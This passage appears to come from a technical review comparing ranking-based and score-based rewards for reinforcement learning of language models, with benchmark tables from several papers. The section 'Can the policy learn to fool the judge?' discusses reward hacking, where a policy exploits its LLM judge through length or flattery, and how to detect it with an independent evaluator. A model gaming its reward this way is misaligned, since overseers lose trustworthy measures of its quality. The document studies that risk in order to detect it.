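The Qwen results average three training runs, while each GLM result comes from one. The method first computes advantages from quality alone, then adds a bonus only to responses that have a positive advantage and are shorter than the average such response. Length can therefore change how strongly training reinforces a response, but not whether it does. The bonus shrinks when the good responses clearly differ in quality.

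Weng and colleagues studied another method that adjusts rewards, Group Relative Reward Rescaling, to find out why such adjustment reduces quality. On stored responses, the method reversed the sign of 5.1% of advantages when a scalar model had scored the responses and 11.5% when a language-model judge had graded them. When they set the reversed advantages to zero during training, the policy kept 86.8% of the quality gain instead of 75.5%, at about the same length, so sign reversals explain only part of the loss.

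A ranking makes the problem easier to avoid because the developer knows the gaps between rewards in advance. If eight ranks have evenly spaced rewards from 1 to 0, neighbouring ranks differ by 1/7. A length adjustment that differs by less than 1/7 between the shortest and longest responses can't change the judge's order.

### Can the policy learn to fool the judge?

Reward hacking is another name for the over-optimisation that the KL penalty is meant to limit. To detect it, developers need a measure they did not use in training.

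In Weng and colleagues' runs without length control, a second measure revealed a decline that the judged scores didn't show. After training on the scalar model's scores, GLM-4.7-Flash rose from 47.5 to 80.6 on a creative-writing test judged by GPT-4.1, but fell from 53.0 to 40.1 on IFBench, which tests whether responses follow instructions that a program can verify. These results don't prove that the policy exploited errors in the scoring, since its stories may really have improved while it got worse at following instructions.

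Comparing responses should protect against some tricks. If every response in a group opens with the same flattering sentence, the judge has to compare them on something else, whereas a pointwise judge may give them all full marks. Yang and colleagues expect scores to saturate like this on criteria that are easy to satisfy, and one of their results is consistent with this. A policy trained on a single overall score per response fell from 38.60 to 32.14 on Deep Research Bench between the first and second passes through the data, back to where it had started, while the policy trained on round-robin win rates kept improving.

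However, another policy in the same experiment also trained on a separate score for each criterion, using GDPO to combine them. Its score rose from 40.61 to 50.71, so scoring responses separately doesn't always cause a decline. Qwen2.5-72B was the judge in both training and evaluation, so a policy that had learned to exploit the judge's preferences would have scored well on the benchmark.

The experiments in *RRC* are stronger evidence, because GPT-5 evaluated the chat responses and MMLU-Redux has right answers. With the larger judge and a policy that reasons before it responds, AlpacaEval2 scores rose by about 11 to 12 points when the reward was a win count. The MMLU-Redux score was 55.4 before training, and it stayed close to that when wins were counted against siblings (55.1) or anchors (55.4). It fell to 52.7 when the reward came from the scalar model and to 51.4 when it was the judge's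 token probability. Each result comes from a single run, but training on win counts doesn't seem to have damaged the policy's knowledge.

Comparison may also make hacking worse. A score can't rise past the top of its scale, but a response can always outrank its siblings by being a little longer or more flattering. A ranking also rewards a trivial difference as much as a large one. And with sibling rewards, the training curve stays flat, so it doesn't reveal the hacking.

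*ArenaRL* shows how hard it is to rule out overfitting to the judge. Qwen3-Max was the judge during training and also one of the two evaluators, alongside Claude 4 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues report the average of the two evaluators' results, so a policy that did better with Qwen3-Max than with Claude could go unnoticed. They also found that the evaluators agreed with people in 73.9% of cases, and take this as a sign that the policy hadn't simply overfitted to its judge. But if the policy had learned to fool its judge, the disagreements would be concentrated among the comparisons it won, and the overall agreement rate can't show whether they were.

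A test on business data from the mapping service Amap is more convincing. Accuracy appears to have risen from 75% to 83% on place searches, which have explicit criteria for success. But it is also harder for a policy to fool a judge on these searches than on travel plans.

A more direct test would compare each saved version of the policy with the same stored answers, using both the training judge and a judge from another developer. If the win rate kept rising with the training judge but levelled off or fell with the other, the policy would probably be learning the training judge's weaknesses. Human evaluators could then check a sample of the responses on which the judges disagreed.

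## Do ranking rewards train better models than scores?

In most published comparisons, a policy trained on rankings outperforms the same policy trained on scores given to each response separately. But the difference ranges from slightly below zero to 39 points, and the largest differences come from the least fair comparisons.

### Chat and writing

The fairest comparisons are in *RankBuffer* and *MatrixReward*. Each paper trains Qwen3-8B with many methods, using the same judge, prompts and number of training steps for all of them. In both papers, the policy writes eight responses per prompt, and the judge grades or compares them using three to five criteria written for that prompt. *RankBuffer* trains for 200 steps with a 30-billion-parameter judge, while *MatrixReward* trains for 480 steps with different prompts and a newer 35-billion-parameter judge.

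The table shows average scores over AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard v2, WildBench and WritingBench.

| Method | What the judge does | *RankBuffer* runs | *MatrixReward* runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | grades | 45.7 | 52.9 |
| GDPO | grades | 48.6 | 55.6 |
| GRPO | grades | 53.1 | 54.8 |
| DAPO | grades | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Repeated knockouts (Tournament-GRPO) | compares | 56.8 | 57.8 |
| Seeded elimination (ArenaRL) | compares | 57.5 | 58.6 |
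| Round robin, win rates converted to ranks | compares | 56.4 | 61.5 |
| Round robin, win counts | compares | 57.7 | 61.8 |
| The paper's own method | compares | 57.3 | 63.0 |

In both sets of runs, every ranking method listed beats every method that uses grades. Random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain such a regular pattern. In the *RankBuffer* runs, even the lowest-scoring of the five ranking methods is 2.9 points above DAPO.

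Most of the improvement over the untrained policy doesn't depend on ranking, though. In the *RankBuffer* tests, GRPO with ordinary grades raised the average score by 18.0 points from the untrained policy's 35.0, and switching to *RankBuffer*'s rankings added another 4.2. The choice of algorithm also mattered more than the choice between grades and rankings, since DAPO beat Dr. GRPO by nearly 8 points using the same kind of grades.

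Comparisons can also do worse than grades. The fixed-anchor method, whose stored answers the policy soon outgrew, averaged 51.6, below both GRPO and DAPO.

These two sets of runs are not independent. *MatrixReward* and Tournament-GRPO share three authors, and the code for *RankBuffer* is in the same GitHub account as the code for Tournament-GRPO. Other teams developed ArenaRL and the round robin with win counts, so the runs are outside tests of those two methods. The results are somewhat more credible because the researchers' own earlier method, Tournament-GRPO, did worse than both.

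### Where the lead comes from

The averages combine benchmarks with very different results. The next table shows how far the round robin with win counts was ahead of GRPO with grades on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Lead in *RankBuffer* runs | Lead in *MatrixReward* runs |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 10.2 | 19.8 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| WildBench | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| WritingBench | 3.3 | 1.0 |

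AlpacaEval 2 accounts for more than half of the total lead in the first set of runs and 70% in the second. In the *MatrixReward* runs, GRPO with grades scored 62.0 on WritingBench, slightly higher than three of the four ranking baselines.

In AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2, an evaluator compares each response with a stored answer, while in WritingBench it grades each response on its own. In both papers, the model that supplied the training rewards was also the evaluator. This could favour ranking on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2, because the policies trained on rankings had already been rewarded for winning that model's comparisons. Using the same model for both roles doesn't automatically favour ranking, since the policies trained on grades learned from it too.

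A large gain in win rate may also reflect a small but real improvement. A win rate counts a narrow win as much as a wide one, so slightly improving most responses can raise it a lot while barely changing the average grade. If the policy has instead learned the judge's preferences, much of its lead should disappear under a new evaluator, whereas the lead from a real improvement should remain.

*RankBuffer* also used several times as many judge tokens as GRPO with grades. GDPO, a pointwise method, used nearly as many as *RankBuffer* because it graded every criterion in a separate call, but it averaged only 48.6. More grading therefore doesn't guarantee a better policy, although GDPO's different reward normalisation may also have affected its score.

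A better control would be to grade each response several times under GRPO and average the grades. The judge in *RankBuffer* used deterministic decoding, so repeated calls would have returned nearly the same grade. The developer would need to sample the grades or use the expected score, as in the *Judgment Distribution* experiments.

### Research reports and a second evaluator

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search the web and write long reports, then tested it on Deep Research Bench. In the first two columns of the table, the evaluator is Qwen2.5-72B, which was also the judge during training. In the third, it is Qwen3-30B-A3B, which was not used to train these policies. The last column shows results on HealthBench-Professional, a medical test. The last two columns are for policies saved after the first pass through the training data.

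| Reward | First pass | Second pass | New evaluator | Medical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 32.1 | – | 14.1 | 47.3 |
| GRPO, one overall grade | 38.6 | 32.1 | 30.5 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, a grade per criterion | 42.8 | 41.2 | 24.2 | 50.6 |
| GDPO, a grade per criterion | 40.6 | 50.7 | 33.5 | 48.2 |
| Round robin | 46.3 | 50.6 | 35.5 | 51.7 |
| Tournaments, average of all settings | 47.1 | 51.8 | 40.6 | 51.6 |
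| Tournaments, best setting | 52.3 | 55.1 | 43.1 | 52.5 |

In the second column, the advantage of ranking rewards depends heavily on the baseline. The best of ten tournament settings is 13.9 points ahead of GRPO with a grade per criterion, but only 4.4 ahead of GDPO, which uses the same kind of grades. On average, the ten settings lead GDPO by 1.1 points, but four of them are behind it. The round robin is level with GDPO.

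The round robin was well ahead of GDPO after the first pass, so comparisons may mainly speed up learning here. But GRPO beat GDPO by 4.4 points on chat prompts in the *RankBuffer* runs. A developer who chooses grades therefore has to find out which algorithm suits the task, while rankings worked reasonably well with ordinary GRPO in all of these experiments.

The new evaluator's results support the view that the lead is partly real. All four tournament settings it evaluated beat every other method, though the round robin's lead over the best pointwise method shrank from 3.5 points to 2.0.

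The policy trained by GRPO on a grade per criterion did much worse with the new evaluator. After the first pass, it was the best of the pointwise policies according to the training judge but the worst according to the new evaluator. It seems to have learned to meet the criteria as the training judge applies them. This is evidence against using GRPO with per-criterion grades, but not against GDPO, which used the same grades and dropped much less with the new evaluator.

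Both evaluators belong to the Qwen family, so they may share some preferences. Yang and colleagues also applied the new evaluator only to policies from the first pass, before GDPO caught up with the round robin.

The results on the medical test are much closer. The round robin leads the best pointwise method by 1.1 points, and the average tournament setting leads it by 1.0. The policies had trained on research questions, so this test shows the improvement carries over to another field, but the small gaps give little reason to prefer one type of reward over the other.

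Yang and colleagues also changed the policy and the judge. The table shows scores after the second pass. The last column averages the scores from four tournament settings in which the judge read four responses at a time.

| Policy | Judge | GRPO, one overall grade | GRPO, a grade per criterion | Tournaments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 32.1 | 41.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-72B | 39.2 | 41.7 | 47.9 |
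| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 39.0 | 47.7 | 51.7 |

The tournaments score highest in every row, but their lead over per-criterion grading falls from 9.6 points to 6.3 and 4.0. The last two rows don't include GDPO, the only pointwise method that kept up with the tournaments in the main experiment. Scores from different rows also aren't directly comparable. The untrained 7-billion-parameter policy scored 14.1 in the earlier test with Qwen3-30B-A3B but 23.6 in the last row's experiment, although the same model is listed as the judge.

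Yang and colleagues describe the gains as stable because three repeated evaluations gave standard deviations of at most 0.1. Those evaluations used the same saved policies, so they measure how consistent the evaluator is, not how much the result would change if the policy were trained again. Each setting had one training run, which took roughly 1,700 to 3,600 GPU-hours. That much compute explains why repeated training runs are rare in this field.

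### The largest leads

Zhang and colleagues report far larger differences for ArenaRL. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on examples, then trained it with either seeded elimination or pointwise grades. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that uses one probability ratio for the whole response instead of one per token. The table's first two result columns show percentage win rates against stored answers, and the last shows the average score over three public writing benchmarks.

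| Method | Open-Travel | Open-DeepResearch | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 16.4 | 16.7 | 72.2 |
| GRPO | 16.4 | 25.2 | 73.6 |
| GSPO | 17.2 | 25.2 | 73.0 |
| ArenaRL | 41.8 | 64.3 | 80.3 |

The 41.8% on Open-Travel is for groups of 16 responses. With groups of eight, the size used in the comparison of tournament schedules, the method reached only 32.5%, which would reduce its lead over GRPO from 25 points to 16.

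ArenaRL's judge read the policy's reasoning, tool calls and final answer, while the judge for GRPO and GSPO read only the final answer. The evaluators assessed both the process and the answer, so only ArenaRL's reward covered everything in the test.

On Open-DeepResearch, ArenaRL leads GRPO by an average of 42 points on the two criteria for research plans and tool use, and by 38 on the other five, which include accuracy and clarity. The similar size of these leads suggests that ArenaRL's advantage doesn't come only from its judge reading the process, which GRPO's judge doesn't see. But better searches also lead to better answers, so the extra information could have helped on all seven criteria. Only a comparison with a pointwise baseline whose judge also reads the process could show whether this information explains the whole lead.

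Another problem with the Open-DeepResearch win rates is that they count only the tasks on which a policy produced a valid answer. ArenaRL produced one on 99 of the 100 tasks, the fine-tuned policy on 32 and GRPO on 17. GRPO's 25.2% win rate is therefore based on 17 answers and has a standard error of about 10 points. If a missing answer counts as a loss, ArenaRL wins about 64% of the time and GRPO about 4%.

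On this benchmark, ArenaRL mainly taught the policy to finish its attempts with an answer. Zhang and colleagues attribute the unfinished attempts to long searches that overflow the model's context window. A pointwise judge could easily have taught this too, by giving zero to any attempt without an answer. The GRPO baseline instead made the policy finish less often than before, so something else was probably wrong with it.

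GRPO's result on Open-Travel is also unusual because it left the fine-tuned model's win rate unchanged, whereas GRPO with grades greatly improved Qwen3-8B in the *RankBuffer* runs. Long tasks with many tool calls may be harder to grade than chat responses. But in the outside tests on chat and writing, ArenaRL led GRPO by only 4.4 points in the *RankBuffer* runs and 3.9 in the *MatrixReward* runs.

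In ArenaRL's own paper, its lead over GRPO in writing is closer to those figures, at 6.7 points. The lead varies by task. On summaries, ArenaRL scored 73.8 to GRPO's 64.9. On open-ended questions, it scored 79.1, the same as GRPO and a point below GSPO. Zhang and colleagues explain that such questions depend mostly on what the model already knows.

*ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, adds two other pairwise methods to the comparison, BRPO from *Writing-Zero* and the win rates from *Pref-GRPO*. But it trains ArenaRL with reinforcement learning from the start and fine-tunes the other reinforcement-learning baselines on examples first, so the methods don't start from the same point.

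### Comparing responses or only ranking them

Switching from scores to rankings usually shows the judge the responses side by side and also replaces the uneven gaps between scores with fixed steps between ranks. Some experiments make only one of these changes.

*GOPO* ranks responses by a reward model's scores, so it keeps their order and changes only the gaps between their rewards. The paper reports higher rewards than GRPO throughout training, on both training and validation prompts. But GOPO's advantages are also larger than GRPO's, so the higher rewards may only reflect bigger policy updates. When *MatrixReward* tested GOPO with judge grades, GOPO averaged 53.5, slightly below GRPO's 54.8. Converting scores to win rates or ranks also added little in *Pref-GRPO* and in the writing experiments by Niu and colleagues.

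*MatrixReward* also has an experiment that changes only how the judge works. In the main version, the judge compares every pair of responses on each criterion, which gives each response a win rate per criterion. In the pointwise version, the judge grades each response separately on each criterion. The program then applies the same formula to the win rates or the grades.

The formula first gives each criterion a weight. A criterion counts for more if it separates the responses in the group clearly, if it doesn't duplicate other criteria, and if the model that wrote the criteria marked it as important. The program then notes the best and worst weighted value that any response achieved on each criterion, and measures how far each response is from these two extremes:

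$$r_i=\frac{D_i^-}{D_i^++D_i^-}$$

Here $D_i^+$ is the distance to the best values and $D_i^-$ the distance to the worst. Suppose there are two criteria, with best values of 0.4 and 0.3 and worst values of 0.1 and 0.1. A response with 0.3 on both is 0.10 from the best and 0.28 from the worst, so its reward is 0.74. A response with 0.4 and 0.1, the best on one criterion and the worst on the other, gets 0.60.

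The policy trained on comparisons averaged 63.0, and the one trained on grades averaged 57.9. Most of this difference remained when the two methods used a similar number of judge calls. Comparing every pair on every criterion takes 84 to 140 calls per group, while pointwise grading takes 24 to 40. When the judge instead gave its verdicts on all criteria in one call per pair, comparisons took 28 calls, and the policy still averaged 62.2.

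This result is the best evidence that showing the judge two responses together produces a better policy. Like the other results in that paper, it is weakened by the fact that most of the lead is on AlpacaEval 2 and the evaluator is the same judge that was used in training.

How the program combines the comparisons also matters. When *MatrixReward* replaced the distance formula with a weighted average of the win rates, the score fell from 63.0 to 59.8, below the 61.8 of a simple round robin with one overall verdict per pair. More detailed verdicts can therefore produce a worse policy if the program combines them badly.

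### When scores keep up

The pointwise version of *MatrixReward* averaged 57.9, about the same as Tournament-GRPO's 57.8. SAW, another method from 2026, averaged 57.4. It also uses separate grades, but adjusts the weight of each criterion based on how much the rewards vary within a batch. On Arena-Hard v2, SAW and pointwise *MatrixReward* both beat Tournament-GRPO and ArenaRL. So careful use of grades can match the weaker ranking methods, though neither method's average came near those of the two round robins.

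All these experiments used general-purpose models as judges, not judges trained to give consistent grades. Song and colleagues trained a judge of the second kind, and it matched or beat pairwise judges when used to train policies for exam questions. The evidence therefore favours comparisons over grades from a judge without special training, but it doesn't show that comparisons would beat a pointwise judge trained for the task.

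### Human raters and larger models

There is much less evidence from people. The 73.9% agreement between people and ArenaRL's evaluators supports the evaluation method, but it isn't a direct test of whether people prefer ArenaRL's answers to GRPO's. In business tests at Amap, a "core business metric" for open-ended travel planning rose from 69% to 80%, but Zhang and colleagues don't define the metric or include a policy trained on grades. Jia and colleagues did include a policy trained on a scalar model's scores in their human evaluation, but they found no clear preference.

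The policies in the experiments above had 3 to 8 billion parameters. Larger models may write responses that are harder to tell apart, which could make comparisons more useful or make the judge's verdicts less reliable. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that, for a model with 501 billion parameters (23 billion active at a time), pairwise verdicts against an anchor worked better in training than pointwise scores or the judge's raw preference logits. This agrees with the results from the smaller policies, but it is a developer's account of its own training.
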